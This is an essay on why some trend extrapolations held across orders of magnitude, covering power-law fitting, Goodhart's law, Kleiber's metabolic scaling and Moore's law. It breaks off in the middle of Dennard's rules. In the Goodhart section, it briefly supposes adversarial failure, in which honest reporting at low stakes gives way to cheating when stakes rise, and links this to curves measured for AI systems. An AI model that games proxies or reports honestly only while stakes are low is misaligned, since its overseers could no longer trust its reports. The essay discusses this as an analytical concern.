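# Trend Extrapolations That Succeeded Across Orders of Magnitude, and Why

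## What it takes for a trend to hold outside its measured range

Extrapolation means using a pattern fitted in one range to predict values outside it. Engineers extrapolate when they plan for next year's chips, demographers when they project a population, and biologists when they estimate a large animal's metabolism from measurements on small ones. Most extrapolations reach only a little past the data. A few have kept working as one of their variables grew a thousandfold or more, and these need explaining, because a pattern that fits the measured range may not hold beyond it.

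An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold change is three orders of magnitude. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the cost of one watt of solar panel capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost fell by a factor of about 2,330, or a little over three orders of magnitude.

### Exponentials and power laws

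Two kinds of trend account for most of the famous cases. An exponential trend changes by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. It follows p = p₀·e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting value, t is time and μ is the rate of change. Taking logarithms gives log p = log p₀ + μt, so the trend is a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by ten. A cost that falls by 10% a year drops by an order of magnitude about every 22 years.

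A power law relates two quantities by y = a·x^b, so every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^b. With b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in x brings a tenfold increase in y. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic.

Power laws in real systems hold only over a limited range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes these limits for language models, whose average error in predicting text falls as the amount of training data grows. With very little data, a model can only guess, and its error stays on a plateau. With a great deal of data, the error approaches a floor that more data cannot lower. The power law holds in between, and someone who has measured only that range cannot tell where it ends.

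A straight-looking line is also weaker evidence than it appears, because logarithmic axes make large errors look small. A point that is wrong by a factor of two lies only 0.3 orders of magnitude from the line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, examined how badly the usual plotting methods can mislead. They studied probability distributions, such as the sizes of cities or power outages, rather than relations between two measured quantities, but researchers draw the same plots for both. They repeatedly generated 10,000 numbers from power laws with an exponent of 2.5, drew histograms on doubly logarithmic axes and fitted ordinary least-squares lines. The slopes came out between about 1.2 and 1.5, while a better statistical method recovered 2.5 almost exactly.

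"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws. Seven differed from their best-fitting power law by more than chance could plausibly explain. The tests ruled out the log-normal, a rival curve that looks nearly straight on logarithmic axes for a while and then bends away, for only one of the 24. This second result is more worrying for extrapolation, because two curves that can't be told apart within the data may give very different values outside it.

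### A good fit and an advance prediction

Philosophers distinguish accommodation, such as drawing a curve through known points, from prediction, which means fixing a forecast before seeing the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces a long argument over whether the difference matters as evidence. Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue that it does. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out right. Both now have the same list, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. The first person has only shown an ability to copy results, but the second very probably has a method that works, because the chance of calling 99 flips correctly by luck is one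 in 2^99.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason is what supports the hypothesis. In Marc Lange's variation on the coin story, the 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who saw the flips before proposing a hypothesis, because the pattern is plain to both people.

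Trend lines are closer to Lange's version than to Maher's. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, which leaves little room to cheat when fitting thirty points. But people can still cheat, or honestly deceive themselves, by choosing which quantity to plot, which years to include and which points to dismiss as odd. An advance prediction fixes those choices before the result is known.

Few trends were forecast in writing decades ago, so researchers often use hindcasts instead. Farmer and Lafond picked a past date, fitted the trend to the few years before it and forecast the years that followed. Their data on 53 technologies allowed 6,391 such forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years. This is a far better test than checking how closely a line fits the data, because it measures predictive power. It is still not quite an advance prediction, since they chose the method and the technologies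 when the whole record was already available.

### How a small error in the slope grows

Suppose a fitted power law agrees with the true one at the edge of the data, but its exponent is too high by 0.05. Each further order of magnitude in x multiplies the ratio between them by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. The prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 after four orders of magnitude and 2.5 after eight. An exponent that is off by 0.2, a much smaller error than Clauset and colleagues got from least-squares lines, makes the prediction wrong by a factor of more than six over four orders of magnitude.

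An error of a factor of 1.6 matters more when the trend is shallow. It is minor for a quantity that grows ten-thousandfold over a range of four orders of magnitude. But if the true exponent is only 0.05, the quantity changes by only a factor of 1.6 over that range, so the error is as large as the trend.

Trends in time have a similar problem, and Farmer and Lafond worked out its size. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in units of the yearly noise, is

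(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where m is the number of yearly changes that went into estimating the average. The τ inside the second bracket comes from shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the slope. The two are equal when τ = m, so once a forecast reaches further forward than the record reaches back, the slope contributes most of the expected error. With five years of data and a twenty-year horizon it contributes four fifths.

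All of this arithmetic assumes that the trend keeps its shape. Zhao and Ren illustrate with synthetic data how the uncertainty around an extrapolated power law widens with logarithmic distance from the fitted range. But their band assumes that the power law still holds, so error bars of this kind don't cover the possibility that the curve changes.

### Many curves through the same points

It is always logically possible for a trend to fit every measurement and still fail outside the measured range. If a curve passes through n points measured at x₁, x₂, … xₙ, adding c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) gives a new curve that fits exactly as well, because the added term is zero at every measured point. At any other x, the two curves can differ by any amount, depending on c.

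The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and was observed before some future date t, or if it is blue and was not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first description implies that emeralds dug up after t will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue. Whether a color's definition needs a date depends on which color words you start with. Grue needs one if you start with green and blue. But if "bleen" means blue if observed before t and green otherwise, someone brought up on grue and bleen would need the date to define green. So the data don't determine which description to extrapolate, and simplicity of wording doesn't obviously determine it either.

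Knowing the mechanism, the process that produces a trend, often shows where the trend will stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives an example. The speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 kilometres an hour for the large ocean liners of 1900 to 885 for the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average of 5.6% a year. Had that rate continued, passengers in 2014 would have been crossing oceans at nearly 19,000 kilometres an hour. Apart from Concorde, however, speeds have barely changed since 1958. An aerodynamicist could have predicted this from the steep rise in drag and fuel consumption near the speed of sound, though nothing in the earlier speeds suggested it. The airliner had reached the edge of a regime, a range of conditions within which the same mechanism dominates.

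### Famous trends are a selected sample

Trends become famous because they last. If each of a thousand trends had an even chance of breaking in any given decade, about thirty would survive fifty years by luck alone, and those thirty would be the ones with names and textbook charts. A collection of successes therefore cannot show how often extrapolation works. That requires records of the failures too, which people rarely keep.

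Moore's law, the best-known technology trend, is also a poor sample because it is unusually fast. It describes the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and that growth settled at about 46% a year, by IEEE Spectrum's figures. By comparison, American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century.

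Even careful studies have to start from a filtered list. Farmer and Lafond gathered 66 cost records, chosen mainly because they were available, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement over the full period. The 13 they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose estimated cost trend was upward. The filter suits their question, which is about improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through one of those records would not have known whether it would pass.

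### Proxies, goals and optimization pressure

Extrapolation is also difficult when people act on a measured quantity to get something else. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn and rewards teachers for test scores. Learning is the goal, and the test score is the proxy, the measured quantity that people optimize in its place. Optimization pressure is how strongly they select or change outcomes to raise the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the simplest formal version. A regulator accepts only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds some threshold, and raising the threshold adds pressure. People usually observe the link between proxy and goal under low pressure and then extrapolate by relying on it under high pressure.

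Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) illustrates all four using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

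Regressional failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Choosing the highest proxy then also selects for large errors, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in MIRI's example is only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres) tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well. This failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can follow a simple rule. If goal and error follow independent bell curves with mean zero and equal spread, the expected goal is half the proxy at every level, so doubling the proxy still doubles the expected goal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes that regressional failure is a form of Goodhart's law, and the bell-curve case gives some reason to agree, since the expected goal still rises with the proxy, though by half as much.

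In extremal failure, very high values of the proxy occur in conditions unlike those where people first observed the link. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A fitted relation may omit terms that are negligible in the observed range but large beyond it, or the process may change at some boundary, as the relation between wind speed and altitude does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

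A toy example from Garrabrant shows how such a failure can follow a long run of success. Points form a bell-shaped cloud in which proxy and goal are correlated, and no point lies beyond a certain distance from the centre. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, more draws at first give a higher goal value too. With enough draws, the point we keep lies at the far edge in the direction of the proxy, where the goal value is back near its average.

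Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players tend to be tall. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if scouts select players by height, aspiring players have a reason to lie about theirs.

The four kinds of failure differ in how much warning they give. A regressional gap shows up at low pressure, where people can measure it and extrapolate, and some of the curves that researchers have measured for AI systems depend on the hope that such extrapolation holds. A small trial intervention can expose a causal mistake. Extremal failure may leave no trace in the observed range. Adversarial failure may not appear until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile, and a record of honest reports at low stakes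 is little help in predicting when that will be.

Price trends and proxies thus raise the same three questions:

1. How far ahead of the data did the prediction reach, and did anyone fix it before the outcome was known?
2. What produced the regularity?
3. What changed when it bent or broke?

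## Metabolic rate and body size

An animal's metabolic rate is the energy it uses per unit of time, nearly all of which leaves its body as heat. To compare species, physiologists use the basal rate, which they measure in a resting, fasting adult at a temperature where it uses no extra energy to warm or cool itself. Large animals use more energy than small ones, but less per kilogram. A steer gives off about 12 kilocalories of heat a day per kilogram of body weight, and a ring dove about 130.

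The oldest explanation is based on surface area. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, trace it to 1838, when Sarrus and Rameaux argued that a warm-blooded animal must produce heat as fast as it loses heat through its skin. If animals of different sizes have the same shape, their surface area grows as the square of their length and their mass as the cube. Metabolic rate should then grow as the 2/3 power of mass.

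Max Kleiber (1932), in *Body Size and Metabolism*, tested this "surface law" on 13 groups of animals, from ring doves weighing 150 grams to steers weighing 679 kilograms. The six heaviest groups gave off an average of 1,182 kilocalories a day per square metre of skin and the six lightest only 670, so heat output per square metre still rose with body size. Kleiber then divided metabolic rate by various powers of body weight and found that the 0.74 power removed this trend. On that measure, the groups varied by about 8% around their mean, compared with 34% per square metre and 80% per kilogram.

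Kleiber admitted that his data could not show whether the true exponent was 2/3 or 3/4. The heavier steers, at one end of his table, weighed about 4,500 times as much as the doves at the other and gave off 424 times as much heat. That ratio falls between the 274 predicted by an exponent of 2/3 and the 552 predicted by 3/4. He later settled on 3/4, partly because it was easy to work out on a slide rule, and biologists now call the relation Kleiber's law.

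The choice of exponent matters more over a wider range of body mass. A 3,000-kilogram elephant has 100,000 times the mass of a 30-gram mouse. With an exponent of 2/3, the elephant would use about 2,150 times as much energy as the mouse. With 3/4 it would use about 5,600 times as much, and with 1, or simple proportion, 100,000 times. Over this range it is therefore easy to tell 3/4 from 1, but telling 3/4 from 2/3 means detecting a factor of 2.6 among species that also differ in diet, climate and ancestry.

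### How far the line reached

Kleiber's line did very well among mammals. Researchers have now measured species ranging from 2.4 grams to an orca of about five tonnes, which widens the mass range from 4,500-fold to about two million-fold. Kleiber's 13 groups averaged 71.8 kilocalories a day per kilogram to the power 3/4. Across the wider range, metabolic rate rises about 70,000-fold, and a line with that average stays within a factor of two of the curve that Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues fitted to 636 mammal species in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010).

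Few extrapolations from 13 data points have worked as well as Kleiber's, which he published before most of the later data existed. The blue whale's agreement with the trend doesn't test it, because the metabolic rate listed for it in the data sets is an estimate extrapolated from smaller species.

Extending Kleiber's line down to a resting bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram gives a prediction of about 20 watts per gram. That is some 5,000 times the average Ilker and colleagues calculate across all kinds of organisms, about 0.004 watts per gram, and differences in temperature account for only a factor of two or three. The prediction is not far below their estimate of an unrealistic ceiling, 33 watts per gram, which life would reach if all its energy-consuming enzymes worked as fast as the fastest known motor protein.

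Across the full range of organisms, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass. In data from Ilker and colleagues covering 22 orders of magnitude in mass, 86% of organisms have a rate per gram within a factor of ten of the average. *Mean mass-specific metabolic rates are strikingly similar across life's major domains* (2010), a survey of 3,006 species, describes the same pattern over a 10^20-fold range in mass. In 1960, Hemmingsen had kept the 3/4 slope for single-celled organisms, but only by giving them a separate line, well below the lines for cold-blooded and warm-blooded animals. Extending either animal line to single-celled organisms would therefore have matched his slope but overestimated their metabolic rates.

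### How a branching network gives 3/4

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed that the exponent comes from the branching tubes that supply the body's cells. Their argument is easiest to follow for blood vessels. Starting from the aorta, each vessel splits into n narrower ones, until there are N capillaries.

1. Capillaries have the same length, width and flow speed in every animal. Each delivers the same amount of oxygen, so metabolic rate B is proportional to N.
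2. The network fills the body. Each vessel serves a sphere of tissue as wide as the vessel is long, and the spheres at each level of branching add up to the same total volume. If a vessel of length l splits into n vessels of length l′, then l³ = n·l′³, so l′/l = n^(−1/3). Working back from the capillaries, the length of the aorta is proportional to N^(1/3).
3. Branching preserves cross-sectional area, so that r² = n·r′² for vessels of radius r and r′. The total cross-section is then the same at every level and is proportional to N.
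4. The blood at each level fills a volume equal to the total cross-section times the length. Because lengths shrink by a constant factor from level to level, the sum over all levels is nearly a fixed multiple of the aorta's own share. Total blood volume is therefore proportional to N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).
5. Blood makes up about the same fraction of the body in all mammals, so body mass M is also proportional to N^(4/3). Hence B ∝ N ∝ M^(3/4).

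An animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries as another needs an aorta with 1,000 times the cross-section and ten times the length. Its blood volume, and so its mass, is 10,000 times as large, while its metabolic rate is only 1,000 times as large. Mass grows faster because blood travels farther in a bigger body, so each capillary needs more vessel volume to supply it.

The third step carries most of the weight and holds for only part of the circulation. In large arteries, where blood moves in pulses, area-preserving branches avoid reflecting the pulse back toward the heart. In narrow vessels friction dominates, and the design that wastes least energy preserves the sum of the cubes of the radii instead. The total cross-section then widens toward the capillaries, and a network built entirely this way would have an exponent close to 1. A real circulation has both kinds of vessel, which gives

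M = c₀·B + c₁·B^(4/3),

where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. The second term dominates only in large animals. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, point out that the model gives exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large body. For real mammals it predicts exponents somewhat above 3/4, and the smaller the mammal, the higher the exponent. This is a useful consequence, because it gives the theory something to predict besides the number it set out to explain.

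It is also unclear why the supply network should determine an animal's resting metabolic rate. A supply limit should constrain metabolism most during exertion, yet Agutter and Wheatley (2004), in *Metabolic scaling*, cite studies in which the maximum metabolic rate of birds and mammals scales with an exponent of 0.88. They argue that tissue demand, more than supply, sets the resting rate in warm-blooded animals.

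The surface-area argument is no more secure. It wrongly assumes that every animal loses heat equally easily through each square centimetre of skin and faces the same temperature difference between its body and the air. Fur insulates better as mammals get larger, up to about 10 kilograms, and large animals can rest in colder air without raising their metabolism, as a polar bear can at −30°C. According to Ilker and colleagues, the temperature difference that a resting mammal tolerates grows roughly as M^0.2. If heat loss per unit of area and per degree fell as M^(−0.12), the surface-area argument would also give an exponent of 3/4.

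### Curvature among mammals

On logarithmic axes, the slope of the mammal data gets steeper as body size increases. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies lead to a model*, fitted separate lines to different size classes in two large collections. In the larger one, with 619 species, the exponent was 0.65 below 200 grams, 0.72 from there to 10 kilograms, and 0.90 above 10 kilograms. The last exponent is based on only 31 species and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.10. The exponents rose similarly in the other collection, which had 391 species.

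Kolokotrones and colleagues instead fitted one smooth curve, adding a squared term to the straight line. In the 447 species for which they also had body temperatures, the local exponent rose from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest. Without a temperature correction, their curve accounted for 96.1% of the variation in metabolic rate, against 95.8% for a straight line. The gain in fit was small, but the curve also gave good values for an orca and an Asian elephant, which they had left out of the fitting, while the straight line did not.

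The bend also explains much of the long dispute over whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4. A straight line fitted to curved data takes the slope of the curve where most of the points lie. Kolokotrones and colleagues could largely reproduce the exponents from straight-line fits to eight earlier data sets knowing only how body masses were distributed in each. Samples with few large mammals gave lower exponents.

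However, their curve is a poor guide outside mammals, and its squared term describes the bend but does not explain it. The slope reaches 1 at about 100 tonnes, near the size of a blue whale, and they suggest that this may limit animal size. Below about a billionth of a gram the slope is negative, which would mean that smaller cells use more energy than larger ones.

Not everyone accepts that there is a bend. Griebeler and Werner (2016), in *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*, analysed 519 species in 17 orders (groups such as rodents and primates). Straight lines fitted better than curves in all but two of the groups they tested, although no single exponent fitted every order. Their sample had no whales or elephants, where a bend would show most. Still, pooling straight lines with different slopes can produce what looks like a curve,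 and orders of large species do tend to have steeper lines.

The direction of the bend is the main problem for the network theory. The theory predicts that the exponent rises toward 1 in small mammals, but in the data it falls toward 2/3 or below. Kolokotrones and colleagues, who included all three researchers behind the 2008 analysis, tried several changes to the model. In the original, blood flow changes from pulsing to smooth a fixed number of branchings above the capillaries. If this transition instead happens a fixed fraction of the way from the heart to the capillaries, the curve bends the right way and fits almost as well as the squared term. But they found this version after seeing the bend, so the good fit is not a successful prediction. They said a fuller energy calculation was needed to determine whether this version is physically realistic.

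A recent attempt to justify the 3/4 exponent has the same problem. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem* (Marchesi, 2026) argues that the 1997 derivation fails under its own geometric assumptions, and derives the exponent from pulse waves instead. The formula is dα/(2d + α), where d is the number of spatial dimensions and α depends on the physics of flow at each branching. In three dimensions, α = 2 gives 3/4 and α = 3 gives 1. Marchesi predicts that the exponent rises to about 0.9 in small mammals and invertebrates. Many invertebrates have exponents near that value, but the small mammals in Painter's collections had exponents below 2/3.

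### Other groups, other exponents

Outside mammals the exponents spread further. The fits by Ilker and colleagues also show how much size explains in each group, once simple proportion to mass has been taken out:

| Group | Exponent | Variation in rate per gram that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.66 | 84% |
| Mammals | 0.73 | 79% |
| Cold-blooded animals | 0.80 | 42% |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 0.86 | 15% |
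| Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus | 1.11 | 3% |

The exponents for birds and mammals are close to the 0.64 and 0.734 that Brody and Procter reported in 1932 from a little over 50 species. The groups at the bottom of the table show barely any trend with size.

DeLong and colleagues concluded in 2010 that metabolic rate rises faster than mass in bacteria, in proportion to mass in protists (mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus) and more slowly than mass in animals. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the work states that Kleiber's law "does not apply universally across organisms". James Brown, one of the three originators of the network theory, worked on the study.

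The exponent for bacteria is uncertain. *Life's Energy and Information* explains that microbiologists usually measure the metabolic rate per gram of cells without measuring the cells' size. The sizes in the data came from separate sources and were often estimated from cell length. Errors in size tend to hide any relationship between size and rate per gram. They don't affect the measured rates, though, so they don't explain why Kleiber's line is off by a factor of 5,000 for bacteria.

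Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, counted 358 studies from 1900 to 2019 that reported significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a single value of 3/4. Specific cases give a better sense of the size of the deviations than this tally does. Comparisons within single species give average exponents of about 0.67 for reptiles, 0.83 for insects and 0.88 for spiders. Even populations of one kind of small crustacean differ, with steeper scaling in springs that have no predatory fish. A general law based on how resources flow through the body's transport networks would not predict an effect from predators.

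Supporters of the network theory have several replies. *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems* (West and Brown, 2005) argues that a few general constraints explain quarter-power relations in circulation, growth and plant structure, so a deviation in one group shouldn't be enough to reject the theory. *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004) defends the 3/4 exponent itself, partly by averaging species within size classes so that the many small mammals don't outweigh the few large ones. Other defenders treat 3/4 as a central tendency and attribute much of the spread in measured exponents to studies that cover too narrow a range of sizes.

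Glazier answers that last point with evidence that deviations from 3/4 are more common over wider mass ranges. Of 642 scaling relationships within animal species, about half differed significantly from 3/4, and the share rose to 88.5% among those covering at least 2.5 orders of magnitude in mass. A wider range also makes small deviations easier to detect, which weakens this evidence. New studies also continue to find exponents near 3/4. *The thermodynamic opportunities hypothesis*, a 2026 study of flatfish, found an exponent of 0.74 from 246 measurements and excluded both 2/3 and 1.

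Some defenders restrict the 3/4 law to organisms with closed networks of vessels. Glazier objects that such organisms are a small minority of species and that their exponents also vary. The restriction is still a reasonable way to defend an extrapolation, because a proposed mechanism should come with limits on where it applies. It also implies that there is no particular reason to expect animals without blood vessels to follow the law.

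### The flatworm with the right exponent

The planarian *Schmidtea mediterranea* is a freshwater flatworm with no circulatory system. It grows when fed and shrinks when starved, between about half a millimetre and 20 millimetres in length. Adults vary more than a thousandfold in mass and don't seem to age, so comparing them avoids most of the differences that make comparisons between species so hard to interpret.

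For *Body size-dependent energy storage causes Kleiber's law scaling of the metabolic rate* (2019), Thommen, Werner and colleagues sealed worms in vials grouped by size, from two large worms in a vial to 130 tiny ones, and measured their heat output for more than a day. Metabolic rate rose with mass with an exponent of 0.75 ± 0.01 over nearly three orders of magnitude, a fit to Kleiber's law that few data sets of any kind match.

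Large worms have a lower metabolic rate per gram because more of each gram is stored fat and glycogen. To test the usual explanation for a 3/4 exponent, that cells work more slowly in larger animals, the researchers counted cells both by breaking worms apart and staining the nuclei and by measuring a protein that packages DNA. Each cell gave off about a trillionth of a watt whatever the worm's size, but large worms had more mass per cell because of the stored fuel.

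The arithmetic is the same as in the network theory. Metabolic rate is proportional to the number of cells, so if mass grows as the 4/3 power of that number, metabolic rate grows as the 3/4 power of mass. But the worm's extra mass is stored food, whereas in the network theory it comes from a larger blood supply for each capillary.

Fuel storage can't fully explain the exponent in mammals, because tissue from larger species uses less oxygen per gram when kept alive outside the body. Agutter and Wheatley report that brain and kidney tissue from a horse uses half as much per gram as the same tissue from a mouse, and liver tissue a quarter as much. So at least two processes produce an exponent near 3/4, and there are several other candidates.

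In the 1970s Thomas McMahon derived the 3/4 exponent from the proportions that keep limbs from buckling. If an animal's mass M grows as length times diameter squared, and length can only grow as the 2/3 power of diameter, then diameter squared grows as M^(3/4), and so does the power of its muscles. This explanation is limited because muscles do little work in an animal at rest, and many organisms have no muscles.

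An exponent near 3/4 can arise from a combination of processes that scale with other exponents. In *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues (2018) modeled metabolic rate as the sum of a term proportional to M, for energy that cells use, and a term proportional to M^(2/3), for heat lost through the surface. The sum fits data from 637 mammal species about as well as the squared-term curve does, with one fewer adjustable parameter. A single power law fitted to the same data has an exponent of 0.72. Ilker and colleagues object to the interpretation because experiments measure all of an animal's heat and don't separate useful energy from waste.

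Painter also used two terms but took their exponents from outside the metabolic data. Organ weights and tissue experiments suggested 0.57 for the brain and the linings of the skin and gut, and 0.86 for muscle, bone and similar tissues. When Painter then fitted the exponents to the metabolic data, the results were 0.56 and 0.91. This agreement is better evidence than a good fit alone, because separate measurements had already given similar exponents. The sum of the two terms also curves upward, as the mammal data do.

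So even a precisely measured exponent is weak evidence about its cause. The same problem arises for neural networks when rival mechanisms predict the same exponent. The cause matters for extrapolation because each candidate implies a different departure from the trend. If energy storage produces the planarian's exponent, the relation should break in worms that can't store fat, however large they are. If the blood vessel network produces an exponent, the relation should break where vessels become too few or too narrow for pulsing flow. If metabolic rate is the sum of two power-law terms, the relation never breaks sharply, but its exponent gradually approaches the larger of the two as size increases.

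### Scaling a drug dose

The ease of working with Kleiber's rule on a slide rule was useful to farm researchers, who estimated animals' metabolism to choose doses of drugs and dietary supplements. An animal with a faster metabolism per kilogram usually clears a drug faster, so it needs more of the drug per kilogram. Larger animals have slower metabolisms per kilogram, so a dose scaled up in proportion to weight tends to be too large for them.

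The best-known cautionary case dates from 1962, when researchers in Oklahoma City injected an elephant called Tusko with 297 milligrams of LSD. He weighed about three tonnes, so the dose was roughly 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, similar to doses that other researchers had given cats. Tusko collapsed within minutes and died less than two hours later. The researchers gave him sedatives after he collapsed, so the cause of death remains uncertain.

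The elephant's dose can be roughly estimated by scaling up from a cat or a human. A 3-kilogram cat given 0.1 milligrams per kilogram receives 0.3 milligrams. For an elephant a thousand times heavier, the equivalent dose is 300 milligrams if dose is proportional to mass, 53 with an exponent of 3/4, and 30 with an exponent of 2/3. Starting instead from a strong human dose of about 0.2 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, the 3/4 rule gives only 3.4 milligrams. Switching from cat to human thus changes the 3/4 estimate by a factor of nearly 16, compared with a factor of less than two for switching between the 3/4 and 2/3 exponents. No exponent for body size corrects for differences in how sensitive species are to a drug.

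Drug developers still scale doses by size, with large margins for error. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2005 guidance on first trials in healthy volunteers starts from the highest dose that caused no significant harm in animals. It scales that dose by body surface area, an exponent of about 2/3, and by default divides the result by ten.

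## Moore's law

Moore's law is harder to interpret than Kleiber's law, because the engineers who kept the trend going knew about it and planned around it. Kleiber's discovery had no effect on how much energy animals use.

### The 1965 forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip company. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that adding components to a chip (mostly transistors, which act as tiny switches) at first makes each one cheaper, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and this number had been doubling roughly every year. Laboratory chips held about 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon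 Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the lowest-cost number to 65,000 in 1975.

Moore had little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, so Moore was projecting growth of three orders of magnitude from data that covered less than two, over a period twice as long as his record. By the formula Farmer and Lafond later derived for technology costs, a misjudged slope accounts for two thirds of the expected error in a forecast that long relative to its data.

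But Moore also had reasons to think the chip he was predicting was possible. Existing manufacturing tolerances allowed about 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He argued that engineering effort alone could reduce the share of defective chips. Heat would not be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and smaller components can run faster at the same power per unit of area. Keynes thought a prediction gets its support from reasons like these.

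The number of components per chip doubled nine times between 1965 and 1975, rather than the ten times Moore had forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. The forecast was too high by a factor of two after roughly 500-fold growth, which is very good for a line through five points. However, the measure had changed. The 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. When Moore reviewed the trend in 1975, he plotted the most complex chips available, the latest of which was a memory chip with an unusually dense design. The change made the trend look somewhat better than it would have under the original measure.

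### The 1975 revision and the record since

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased density about 32-fold. Together these gave a factor of 640. Annual doubling over 16 years gives a factor of about 65,000, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on the gaps and wiring between components.

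Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but the densest memory chips had little wasted space left, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This was slightly cautious, since larger chips and finer lines had produced a doubling every 1.7 years on their own.

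Moore predicted that growth in component counts would slow, although the counts showed no sign of it. He based the prediction on the factors that had produced the growth and how much more each could contribute.

The new rate held up well, though how well depends on the starting point. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz et al., 2012), a database of 790 processors. NVIDIA gives 336 billion for Rubin, its 2026 AI processor, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or one every two years. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every two years would give about 3 trillion in 2026, nine times Rubin's count. This second comparison is partly unfair because memory chips pack components more densely than processors do. It still implies an average doubling time of 2.3 years over nearly seven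 orders of magnitude.

As Moore expected, finer lines became the main source of growth. From 1985 to about 2010, the number of transistors on a processor rose 16,000-fold. The area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, and the largest chips in the comparison were about three times the size of the 1985 chip. The counts form a fairly straight line on a logarithmic plot even though the causes of growth changed.

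### Why smaller transistors were better

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking the type of transistor that chips now use. A voltage on one part of it, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Dennard's rules divide every length and every voltage by the same factor k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so the smaller transistor works in the same way as the larger one. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the consequences, with k typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next:

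1. **Area.** Length and width both shrink by k, so k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. With k = 1.4, that is twice as many.
2. **Speed.** The charge needed to switch a transistor is its capacitance times the voltage. Both fall by k, so the charge falls by k². The current that supplies the charge falls only by k, so switching takes 1/k of the time and the chip can run k times as fast.
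3. **Energy.** Each switch uses energy in proportion to capacitance times voltage squared, which falls by k³.
4. **Power per transistor.** Power is energy per switch times switches per second. It changes by 1/k³ × k = 1/k², or half as much for k = 1.4.
5. **Power density.** There are k² times as many transistors in each square millimetre, and each uses 1/k² of the power, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

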